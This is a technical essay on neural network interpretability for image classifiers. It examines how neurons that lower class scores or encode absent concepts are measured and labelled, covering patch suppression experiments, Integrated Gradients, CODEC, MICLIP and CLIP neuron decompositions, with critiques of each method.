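In VGG-19 and ResNet-50, random patches lowered the activation by about a tenth, while the least activating patches removed most of it. Larger patches had a larger effect. In VGG-19, the average activation fell to 2.14 with least activating patches 32 pixels wide and to −0.38 with patches 64 pixels wide.

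The suppression was weaker in the middle of ResNet-50. With a least activating patch, activation in the first of the four main stages was about a third of its level with a random patch, and in the last stage about a fifth. In the two middle stages it was at least three-quarters.

The results for ViT-B/16 are harder to interpret. Its classifier uses a single summary vector, which hardly changed in response to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues measured each neuron's lowest value at any position in the image. Pasting in a patch chosen for its low values tends to lower that minimum, whether or not it affects the rest of the image.

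Even in the convolutional networks, the drop may overstate the effect on the class scores. These averages must be taken before the ReLU, because an average taken after it can't be negative. Suppose a channel responds to a dog in the centre of the picture and gives 0 in four corner cells of its 7 by 7 grid. If a patch lowers those four cells to −20, the average falls by 1.6. The ReLU then turns the four cells back to 0, and the class scores don't change. In ResNet-50, the measurement also comes before the network adds the values that skip past the block.

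The least activating patches had a significant effect, compared with random ones, on all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most neurons encode absences. That is true by their definition, but such a result is likely because the experiment uses only the eight patches that activate a channel least, out of the 7.2 million produced by sliding the window in steps of 16 pixels over 50,000 pictures of standard size. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found that slightly more than half of the weights in several ImageNet networks are negative, so almost any channel should have some input that lowers its activation. An untrained network would make a good control, since it might show the same effect.

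Another experiment on ResNet-50 gives better evidence that suppression affects predictions. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a pasted patch can also add evidence for another class, as a dog's face would in a picture of a cat. When they kept every neuron from exceeding its activation on the original image, the prediction changed for only 8.2% of images with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. Suppression alone can therefore change predictions, but new evidence for other classes probably explains most of the 84%.

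### What a logical NOT label means

Some labelling programs produce labels containing "NOT". Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical combinations, such as "(cat OR car) AND white". Their program looks for the combination that best overlaps the pixels where a neuron is most active, measured by IoU.

Suppose a neuron's marked area has 100 pixels. "Dog" covers 200 pixels, 80 of them inside the marked area, so its IoU is 80 / 220 = 0.36. If 60 of the dog pixels outside the area are white and none inside are, "dog AND NOT white" covers only 140 pixels, and its IoU is 80 / 160 = 0.50. So the program selects the longer label. But the neuron may just not respond to white dogs. The score doesn't show whether adding something white to a picture of a brown dog would lower the activation.

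Hesse and colleagues tested whether the concepts after "NOT" in a label suppress the neuron by pasting patches of those concepts into images. They used only the channels for which the program had found a label with "NOT". In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The "NOT" concepts therefore suppressed the neurons little or no more than random patches did.

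How these labels work helps explain the result. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, point out that "A AND NOT B" covers the same pixels as "A" when A and B never overlap. If no pixel in the dataset belongs to both a setter and a spaniel, adding "NOT spaniel" to "setter" doesn't change which pixels the label covers, even if spaniels strongly suppress the neuron. The "NOT" can only name something that shares pixels with the positive concept, such as a colour or a part, so it will miss many of the competing objects whose absence a classifier could use.

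There are also too many combinations to try, so most programs keep only a few promising labels at each step and can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best label, and found that 10 to 40% of the labels from older searches were not the best available when concepts overlapped. A better search would find labels that more closely match where a neuron is active, but they would still not describe what suppresses it.

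### Related dog breeds

To find out what real classifiers use encoded absences for, Hesse and colleagues examined ResNet-50 channels that supplied at least 5% of a class's positive attribution. For each channel, they compared the patches from that class that activated it most with the patches from all classes that activated it least.

They report a recurring pattern in which a channel responds to features of its own class and is suppressed by features of closely related classes. For example, patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed a channel that supports "Border collie". This makes sense for a classifier that has to separate similar breeds. The absence of Leonberger features could help it recognize a Border collie whose snout is partly hidden.

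A label based on the images that activate the channel most would mention only the collie. A list of contributions would then show the channel as a collie feature that raised the score, without mentioning the missing Leonberger. A second label, based on the least activating patches and tested by pasting them into images, could add the Leonberger.

The evidence for the pattern is qualitative. Hesse and colleagues show three channels, with three patches for each, hand-picked from the eight most extreme to show a single concept. The full sets for two of the channels contain several different things. When run on each patch separately, ResNet-50 assigned at least one in each group to a related class, such as German shepherd or squirrel monkey. Hesse and colleagues argue that chance is unlikely to explain this because ImageNet has so many classes. But nearly 12% of those classes are dogs, so dog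 patches are not rare. Counting how often the least activating patches come from related classes across all important channels, and comparing that with random patches, would show whether chance explains the result.

Hamblin and colleagues had been less optimistic about least activating images. They showed 48 people the images that most excited a feature of InceptionV1 and asked them to pick the image that inhibited it most. People did significantly better in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the inhibiting image often has the same colours in reverse, while in the later layers the pairing looked arbitrary. This suggests that the collie example may be clearer than most, although the two studies used different networks and Hamblin and colleagues tested combinations of neurons instead of single channels.

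Karantzas and colleagues found that a monkey neuron's least activating pictures resembled one another about as closely as its most activating ones did. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the least activating pictures can resemble one another even if nobody could guess them from the pictures that excite the neuron.

### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin and colleagues also object to least activating images on principle. A ReLU turns both −1 and −200 into zero, so pushing a neuron far below zero has no further effect on the network's output. In *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of a few InceptionV1 neurons, for example, one neuron that responds to curves averages about −200 before the ReLU and is active in only 11% of cases.

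Negative weights matter when a neuron would otherwise become active by mistake. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a "banana" neuron that has to ignore a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved. With invented numbers, it might behave like this:

| Picture | Excitation | Inhibition | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Duck's bill | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
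| Least activating picture | 0.2 | 9.0 | −8.8 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the duck's bill would activate the neuron at 4.0, almost as strongly as a banana. The least activating picture would still activate it at only 0.2, so inhibition hardly matters for that picture. Hamblin and colleagues call pictures like the duck's bill "maximally tense images" because these pictures strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time.

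The method finds them by multiplying the activation of every neuron in an earlier layer by the gradient of the target neuron's value, much as WWW does with a class score, but it keeps the signs. The positive products add up to the excitation and the negative ones to the inhibition. Their sum closely matched the target neuron's value in networks without batch normalization, a common rescaling step, as long as the earlier layer was not too close to the pixels. The match was much worse with batch normalization, so the method may not transfer well to ResNet-50, which uses it throughout.

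Some tense images for the curve neuron were easy to understand because they had a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and a curve in the opposite orientation in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, so a heat map could not separate them. In these cases, Hamblin and colleagues generated two new images, one exaggerating the exciting features and the other the inhibiting ones.

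### How superposition can mimic inhibition

Because concepts in superposition overlap, an unrelated concept can partly excite a neuron by accident. Negative weights can cancel this excitation, so a tense image does not prove that the network is ruling anything out.

Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks that compute the absolute values of six independent numbers. Twelve hidden neurons are enough to do this exactly, and each input then affects only its own output. With ten, eight or six hidden neurons, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. The inhibition kept the wrong outputs from becoming active, so the networks still gave the right answer when only one input was present. Such an input can lower an unrelated output's value before the ReLU, so the definition of an encoded absence would count it, even though the correct value of that output doesn't depend on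 it.

In a real network nobody knows in advance which concepts a neuron should respond to. Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign, which is that interference from a concept should affect many neurons at once. They chose a set of images for each of 20 neurons in a layer and calculated

uniqueness = number of different images / (number of neurons × images per neuron)

With 100 images for each of the 20 neurons, uniqueness ranges from 0.05, when all the neurons have the same images, to 1, when no two neurons share any. Uniqueness stayed close to 1 in every layer for the images that activated the neurons most, but it fell sharply in the deeper layers for the images with the most excitation and inhibition combined. Some of these images were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. They showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, which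 fits interference better than the explanation that the images contain many separate clues.

A similar check would make the patch experiment more convincing. If the same dog's face suppresses hundreds of unrelated channels, it would be misleading to describe each one as a detector for the absence of dogs. Hesse and colleagues' interpretation becomes much more plausible if the face mainly suppresses channels for other breeds.

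### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Encoded absences can be used to correct a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence. The ISIC collection of skin photographs contains a well-known example of such evidence. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured calibration patches in 46% of its benign images and in none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard classifier on the collection and then inserted patches into malignant images. The classifier's prediction changed to "benign" for 69.5% of those it had classified correctly.

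Hesse and colleagues made the bias stronger by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They compared three ways of training:

- No debiasing.
- Presence debiasing, an existing method, adds a penalty whenever the patch area has a large attribution for the benign score.
- Presence and absence debiasing adds the same penalty for the malignant score on the same benign images, which is a non-target attribution.

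They tested each version on images with the training bias, on images with no patches, and on images where only the malignant lesions had patches. The table gives the average accuracy over the two classes, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Training | Same bias | No patches | Reversed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

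Without debiasing, the network classified nearly every lesion as malignant unless the image contained a patch. Presence debiasing helped a great deal, but a missing patch still pushed the network's prediction toward malignancy. Adding the absence penalty raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 0.66 to 0.74, while accuracy on malignant images stayed at 0.88.

The result can also be explained without encoded absences. If the higher of the two scores decides the prediction, only the difference between them matters. Suppose a patch raises the benign score by 2.0 and doesn't affect the malignant score. A network trained with the presence penalty could instead learn to lower the malignant score by 2.0 in response to the patch and leave the benign score alone. The penalty would disappear, but the patch would favour "benign" just as strongly. Penalizing the patch's effect on both scores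 prevents this, and penalizing its effect on their difference might too.

A network trained without any patches also reached 0.81 on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude from this that their method removed the bias. However, accuracy on the reversed test was only 0.59, and only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch were classified correctly, which suggests that the bias remained. Some of this drop in accuracy may not be bias, because a patch may confuse a network simply by being unfamiliar. When Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier after replacing every coloured patch with artificial skin, inserting patches still changed 33.5% of its correct malignant predictions. Testing the network trained without patches on the reversed images would have shown how much of the drop unfamiliarity explains.

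The added penalty helped most clearly on reversed images. On images without patches, the improvement from 0.77 to 0.81 is small, given that the five training runs varied by about 0.01 to 0.03. When only half of the training images carried the bias, all three versions scored 0.82 or 0.83 on images without patches, but 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64 on reversed ones. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength using results on unbiased images, which someone with only biased data could not do.

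### Imperfect interventions and ambiguous signs

The definition requires adding a concept and changing nothing else, which is impossible in a photograph. A pasted square covers part of the background and adds sharp edges, and removing an object means inventing what goes in its place. Random patches control for the edges, but not for whatever else a chosen patch contains besides the concept. Hesse and colleagues compared patches with cleaner interventions in the two cases where they had created the images. For the green pixel, both methods lowered the score from 0.22 to −0.11. For the skin lesions, adding the coloured patch as in training lowered the malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting in a least activating patch exaggerated the effect, lowering the score to −0.98.

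A concept may also correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a single one. The definition still works if we replace the neuron's activation with a weighted sum of activations, but we then have to find the right weights. A single neuron can be as polysemantic in what suppresses it as in what activates it. For example, a neuron might respond to collies and car wheels and be suppressed by Leonbergers and teapots, so an accurate label would have to name all four.

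The sign becomes ambiguous when the network does not discard negative values. A ReLU turns them into zero, so the neuron passes on nothing. Functions such as tanh treat positive and negative values symmetrically and pass on both, so a network could use −2 to signal that stripes are present and +2 to signal that they are missing. Stripes would then be missing from the most activating images and present in the least activating ones. Kong (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that some language models with smoother functions than the ReLU use negative values to carry information. Removing these values from a small group of neurons damaged the models' grammar more than their other abilities.

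This affects the ViT-B/16 neurons in the patch experiment, because that network has no ReLU between its last hidden layer and the class scores. If a neuron's weight for a class is −2.0 and a patch lowers its activation in the classifier's input from −0.14 to −0.24, the neuron supports that class more strongly, because its contribution rises from +0.28 to +0.48.

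## Measuring whether a hidden neuron raises or lowers a class score

Multiplying a neuron's activation by its class weight gives the correct sign for its effect on the class score only when the neuron feeds directly into the class scores. A neuron in an earlier layer has no class weight. Later layers add its activation to some neurons and subtract it from others, and its effect is lost wherever a ReLU outputs zero. The same activation can therefore raise a class score in one image and lower it in another.

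### Activation times gradient

The usual substitute for the missing weight is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the neuron's activation rises:

contribution = (activation − baseline activation) × gradient

With a baseline of zero, this formula gives the product whose absolute value WWW used to rank its "fish" neurons. The formula is exact for logits in the final layer, but in earlier layers the gradient describes only small changes around the current activation.

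Imagine a "yellow" neuron several layers before the end. Each unit of its activation adds 2 to the goldfinch logit. Above 2.0, it also activates a "lemon" neuron, which subtracts 3 from the logit for each further unit:

effect on the goldfinch logit = 2 × yellow − 3 × ReLU(yellow − 2)

If the activation is 3.0, the effect is 6 − 3 = +3.0. But the gradient there is 2 − 3 = −1, so activation times gradient gives −3.0. The minus sign correctly shows that slightly more yellow would lower the goldfinch logit. It does not mean that the yellow in this picture lowered it, because setting the neuron to zero would reduce the logit by 3.0.

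The gradient can also miss an effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the score to x, although x accounts for all of it.

The product of x and the gradient is sometimes far too large. If the score is ReLU(x − 1) and x is 1.1, the score is only 0.1, but the product is 1.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn of this error in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, although their example uses an x just below 1, where the gradient and the product are both zero.

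### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs instead of using only the last one. The series runs in a straight line from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the real picture. For each pixel value,

contribution = (value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

The contributions then have a property called completeness:

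sum of all contributions = score for the picture − score for the baseline

As the "yellow" neuron's activation rises from 0 to 3.0, the gradient is 2 for the first two-thirds of the way and −1 for the last third. The average gradient is 1, so the contribution is 3.0 × 1 = +3.0, which is the change in the logit. If the baseline is instead the neuron's average activation, and that average is 2.0, the gradient is −1 all the way from 2.0 to 3.0 and the contribution is −1.0.

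| Measure | Baseline of 0 | Baseline of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | +3.0 | −1.0 |

Both Integrated Gradients figures are correct. The neuron raised the logit compared with no yellow and lowered it compared with an average amount of yellow.

In practice, a program adds up the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the total against that value.

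Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method from pixels to hidden neurons, under the name conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that their formula amounts to something simpler. As the picture fades in from the baseline, a program computes for each neuron

contribution = sum over the steps of (gradient × change in the neuron's activation during the step)

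Completeness holds separately for each layer, so the contributions of all the neurons in one layer add up to the whole change in the score. A list that mixes neurons from two layers could therefore count the same effect twice.

A hidden neuron's activation may not rise steadily as the picture fades in. Another version therefore changes a layer's activations directly instead of the pixels, moving them all in a straight line from their baseline to their final values. The two versions give the same total if they start from the same activations, but they can divide it differently among the neurons.

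In the joint-ablation example, later layers used only the larger of the two "fish" neurons' activations, 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B, and multiplied it by 2. On a straight-line path, A's activation is always larger, so A gets the full 4.0 and B gets nothing. If B's activation were instead larger as the picture fades in, until both reached 1.0, and A's were larger after that, each neuron would get 2.0. Completeness guarantees that the contributions add up to 4.0, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided between the neurons.

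### Checking contributions against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an Inception network and compared the resulting drop in the top class's logit with several measures. Over 100 ImageNet pictures, the drop's correlation was 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation alone, so a filter's activation barely predicted the effect of removing it.

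The first figure overstates how well activation times gradient performs because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, removing one filter is much like measuring a gradient. The test also set filters to zero, while conductance measures changes from their activations on a black image, which are not necessarily zero.

The filters with the highest conductance did affect the prediction as a group. Removing them changed the prediction after an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484, and only three of the 100 pictures required removing more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by an older measure, internal influence, changed the prediction for only five pictures.

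Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether contributions predict the effect of removing a group of neurons. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the baseline. They compared the sum of these neurons' contributions with the actual effect of resetting them all to the baseline. Integrated Gradients was no more accurate than simply multiplying the gradient by the activation difference. DeepLIFT, a faster method that passes differences from the baseline back through the layers, reduced the error by 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second.

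So completeness holds for a whole layer but not for a printed list, which always includes only some of the layer's neurons. A drawback specific to DeepLIFT is that it can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

### CODEC: signed contributions throughout ResNet-50

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its method, CODEC, uses Integrated Gradients with ten steps to calculate how much each position in each channel contributed to the highest logit. It then adds up the contributions across positions to get one figure per channel for each image. The calculation for 16 blocks took about four hours on one graphics card.

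In every layer, contributions were sparser than activations (fewer channels accounted for most of the total), and they became sparser with depth. Some of this is expected, because a channel that stays at its baseline contributes nothing, and multiplying the remaining activations by gradients of very different sizes usually makes the result more uneven. Repeating the calculation with shuffled gradients would show how much of the sparsity the network has learned.

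The sign of a channel's contribution shows whether the channel raises or lowers the predicted class's score. An activation map doesn't show this in ResNet-50, because the activations are never negative. Melander and colleagues found that some active channels lowered the score.

Melander and colleagues also compared the positive and negative effects within each channel, summing each separately across positions. In early layers, channels with large positive effects tended to have large negative ones too, but this link weakened in deeper layers. They suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which repeat across an image, and that the opposing effects cancel some of the repetition.

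The network's architecture may explain some of the trend. Early channels have thousands of positions, so a very active channel has many chances to contribute in both directions. After the last block, the network only averages each channel's grid and multiplies the average by a class weight, so all 49 positions of a channel must push a given logit in the same direction when contributions are measured from zero.

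In earlier layers, a single figure for a channel can hide a conflict. Here are invented contributions of two channels to the goldfinch logit:

| Channel | On the bird | On the flowers behind it | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

A list would rank the two channels equally, even though cropping out the flowers could raise the logit by about 2.6 through channel A and leave channel B's effect unchanged. Printing the positive and negative sums side by side would show the difference and take almost no extra work.

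### Modes and the "black widow" test

To find channels that tend to contribute together, CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each autoencoder feature, called a mode, is a list of channels with a weight for each. A few modes together approximately reproduce the contributions for a picture. On average, the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variation.

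The modes include only positive contributions, so they can show which channels jointly support a prediction but not which ones oppose it. Melander and colleagues' formula for ResNet-50 also sums each channel's contributions across positions before discarding negative values, so channel A above would enter as +0.4.

To link modes to classes, Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's strength across the 50,000 images with whether each image belonged to a given class. Modes built from contributions matched classes better than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder was not given the class labels, but the contributions already include information about the network's prediction, because each one measures an effect on the logit of the class the network scored highest. This gives the contributions an advantage over middle-layer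 activations.

Ablation is a fairer test. For the spider class "black widow", Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Over many classes, contribution modes were better than activation modes for identifying the necessary channels. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes from a late block left the network unable to classify dogs but had little effect on other classes.

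The researchers also did the reverse and kept only the selected channels. The network then recognized black widows and almost nothing else. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a network that answered "black widow" for every picture would produce nearly the same result. Counting how many other pictures the network called black widows would show whether it was doing this. The ski-resort ablations avoided the problem by measuring how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes.

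Melander and colleagues also tried CODEC on a vision transformer, ViT-B, where the ablations were less effective. In the deeper half of the network, removing channels chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the class the channels seemed to represent. Some channels that are strongly active for a class may therefore lower its score, while a label based on activations would wrongly suggest that they raise it.

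### MICLIP: labels from images and predictions

Most labelling programs assume that a larger activation means more of the labelled concept. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, reject this assumption, since even a negative activation can support a prediction. Their method learns a label from the pictures a network sees and the classes it predicts:

1. Run 100,000 ImageNet pictures through the network, and record a layer's activations and the predicted class for each one.
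2. Train a single linear layer to turn the activations into a vector in CLIP's space. The vector should be close to CLIP's vector for the picture and to its vector for the name of the predicted class, and far from those of other pictures and classes.
3. Feed the linear layer an activation of 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others. The result is that neuron's own vector.
4. Label the neuron with the word whose CLIP vector is most similar.

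Because the layer is linear, a neuron's vector keeps the same direction at every positive activation and reverses at negative ones, so a label is only valid for one sign of activation.

MICLIP learns which activations accompany which predictions. Shi and colleagues describe the method as causal, but its training doesn't include measuring what happens when an activation changes. MICLIP could therefore label a channel "dog" because it is always active when the network predicts "dog", even if the channel slightly lowers the dog score. Detecting this mistake would require changing the channel's activation and measuring the effect on the score.

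In the standard labelling test on a classifier's final units, MICLIP gave the right class name to all 1,000 units of both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, compared with about 95% for CLIP-Dissect. A much simpler method, which labels each unit with the class on which it is most active on average, got 99.4%. MICLIP is almost certain to do well on this test, because the predicted class is by definition the one whose final unit has the highest value. When the labels came from a list of 20,000 common words, MICLIP's were also closer in meaning to the class names than CLIP-Dissect's, scoring 0.58 against 0.53 on ResNet-50.

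For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues found the five hidden neurons or SAE features that best matched the class name, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first after doubling and then after zeroing.

| Method | ResNet-50 neurons | ViT-B/16 neurons | ViT-B/16 SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average activation | +2.27, −8.98 | −0.19, −1.43 | +3.68, −22.77 |
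| Network Dissection | +0.78, −2.95 | +0.35, −0.37 | +1.12, −4.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.05, −12.31 | +0.19, −0.04 | +5.04, −27.78 |
| MICLIP | +5.32, −17.24 | +0.18, −0.04 | +5.57, −32.04 |

MICLIP clearly did best on ResNet-50's neurons. It had almost no effect on ViT-B/16's neurons but did best on that network's SAE features. Its results in both ViT-B/16 settings were close to CLIP-Dissect's.

These tests cover only neurons that match a class well. A neuron's vector can also point away from a class name, and such neurons are the obvious candidates for lowering the class's score. Doubling them and checking whether the score falls would test whether MICLIP can identify a negative effect.

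### Do predicted classes pull labels towards class names?

MICLIP's only training text is the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Suppose a neuron detects stripes and is active mainly when the network predicts "zebra" or "tiger". Training on predictions would move its vector towards those two names, even if "stripes" described the neuron better. The label might then predict the neuron's effect on the zebra score quite well and still be wrong about what the neuron detects.

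Shi and colleagues trained versions of MICLIP on only images or only predictions, though they did not count how often hidden neurons received class names. They tested each version on ImageNet classes and on a set of textures not used in training. The pairs of numbers again show the effects of doubling and zeroing.

| Trained on | ImageNet, ResNet-50 neurons | ImageNet, CLIP's SAE features | Textures, CLIP's SAE features |
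|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | +3.71, −12.63 | +5.49, −15.25 | +2.84, −6.85 |
| Predictions only | +5.71, −17.98 | +5.32, −16.59 | +1.15, −2.96 |
| Both | +5.32, −17.24 | +5.88, −17.70 | +2.00, −4.98 |

The last two columns use the same network. Training on predictions as well as images improved the results for ImageNet classes and worsened them for textures, as we would expect if predicted classes pull the vectors towards class names. Shi and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training are essential, but the version trained only on images did best on textures. A label pulled towards class names may explain as little in a list of contributions as "street scene" does for the class "street".

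### Labelling CLIP's neurons by what they do to the output

CLIP can act as a classifier by comparing a picture's vector with the vector for each class name and choosing the closest. Anything a neuron adds to the picture's vector can therefore be compared directly with the vectors for words, so the neuron can be given an output-based label without training a separate model.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measures whether hidden neurons raise or lower class scores in a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer. The attention heads in such a network collect information from different patches of the picture. A neuron can affect the output directly, through later heads, or through any combination of later layers. The direct effects are nearly the same for every picture. Removing the neuron to measure its overall effect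 is misleading, because other neurons hold the same information and later layers make up for the loss.

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured only the route from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output:

second-order effect = sum over patches and later heads of (activation × attention to the patch × a fixed vector for that neuron and head)

This measure can give a very different result from actually removing neurons. With the activations of all neurons in layer 9 replaced by averages, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With only the second-order effects averaged and everything else unchanged, its accuracy was 29.6%. Replacing the activations is closer to removing the neurons, because averaging the second-order effects changes only what the neurons send along one route.

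A neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Oikarinen and Weng found that the images that activate a channel most strongly account for only a small part of its effect in ResNet-50. The two findings may be compatible, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by activation instead of by effect and measured changes in loss, which registers small shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

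For each neuron, the effects on different pictures point in roughly the same direction in CLIP's space. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated this direction by a sum of word vectors with positive or negative weights. For neuron 391, "woodworking" and "cedar" had positive weights and "swelling" had a negative one. Neuron 2914 received "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", so it is polysemantic. They needed 128 descriptions per neuron to preserve almost all of CLIP's accuracy, far more than the few quoted here.

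A neuron can raise the score for a class even when the class name has a minus sign in the neuron's description, because word vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "pet" have a similarity of 0.9, and a neuron's direction is 1.0 × dog − 0.5 × pet. Its effect on the score for "pet" is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The minus sign only corrects for the excess "pet" that "dog" contributes. To find out whether a neuron raises or lowers a class score, a program should compare the neuron's whole direction with the vector for the class name.

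Another test by Gandelsman and colleagues, in which they tried to fool CLIP, shows that the labels predict real effects, but not reliably. They looked for words that important neurons linked to the wrong class, used an image generator to make pictures containing those things, and removed unsuitable pictures by hand. For dogs and deer, about 23 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with fewer than one when they chose neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, between 5 and 8 of 100 pictures fooled it.

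### One neuron through several attention heads

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that even a single direction can be too simple a description of a neuron. In the ResNet-based CLIP they studied, 48 attention heads replace the usual averaging after the last convolutional layer. Each head applies its own weights to the output of every neuron in that layer, and a neuron's contribution is the sum of the 48 results.

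Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its contribution through head 21 was largest for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman found sub-concepts of this kind in all six neurons they examined closely, but they chose the six from 30 neurons whose directions already matched a word well.

Their numerical evidence is stronger. Replacing each neuron-head pair's contribution with a single direction left CLIP's accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Using one direction per neuron lowered accuracy to 66.9%, and using four per neuron gave 70.0%. One text label per neuron therefore leaves out information that the network uses.

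Labelling the pairs automatically is still difficult. The top words for the butterfly-clothing pair were "butterfly" (+), "roses" (−) and "grizzlies" (+), and no word in its description referred to clothing. Bu and Gandelsman noticed the clothing sub-concept only by looking at the pictures. They found that many pairs remain polysemantic.

Opposing effects can cancel across heads just as they can across positions. If a neuron labeled "butterfly" adds 1.2 to a class score through one head and subtracts 1.5 through the others, a list of net contributions will show −0.3, and "butterfly" will appear to count only weakly against the class. Both CLIP studies also treat the attention as fixed, so they miss any effect a neuron has by changing which positions a head attends to.

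### What a minus sign supports

The same neuron can appear in several kinds of list, and "negative" means something different in each.

| Method | What a reader can say about a negative neuron |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient from zero | Slightly more activation would lower the score, if the activation is positive |
| Integrated Gradients | The neuron's share of the change from the baseline was negative |
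| Ablation to zero | The score would rise if the activation were zero |
| CODEC's modes | Nothing, because the modes contain only positive contributions |
| MICLIP | Nothing about its effect without an intervention |
| Second-order effect in CLIP | Through later attention heads, the neuron moves the picture away from the class name |
| Neuron-head pair in CLIP | The same, but through one head only |

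Each of these statements describes one picture or one route through the network, and the label may be wrong, so none of them means that the labelled concept counts against the class in general. *What is Missing?* explains that an ordinary list also leaves out concepts whose absence the network encodes.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as the choice of what counts as a feature's "absence". A black image does not represent absence for a neuron that responds to darkness. Suppose that a "dark feathers" neuron has an activation of 3.0 on a black image and 2.0 on a picture of a crow, and that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the crow logit. On the crow picture, the neuron's contribution is −0.5 relative to the black image and +1.0 relative to zero activation.

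*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how the baseline affects pixel heat maps. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the quality score of Integrated Gradients was 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture. For hidden neurons, the average activation is a common alternative baseline. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses it to select the units that matter most for a class in a vision transformer, and ignores the sign so that units that lower the class score are included.

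The choice of target score matters as much as the choice of baseline. CODEC measured effects on the top logit in ResNet-50 but on the top class's probability in ViT-B. A neuron that raises a class's logit can still lower its probability by raising a rival class's logit more. To account for rivals, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a neuron's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the target class. Melander and colleagues also tried the difference between the two highest logits as the target, which gave similarly sparse contributions.

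These two corrections can give different results when a neuron supports a class against most others but favours that class's closest rival over it. To explain why the network gave those two classes similar scores, it is better to measure the neuron's effect on the difference between their logits.

CODEC can also target the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the network is. A negative neuron is then one that made the network more certain, whether the class the network favoured was right or wrong.
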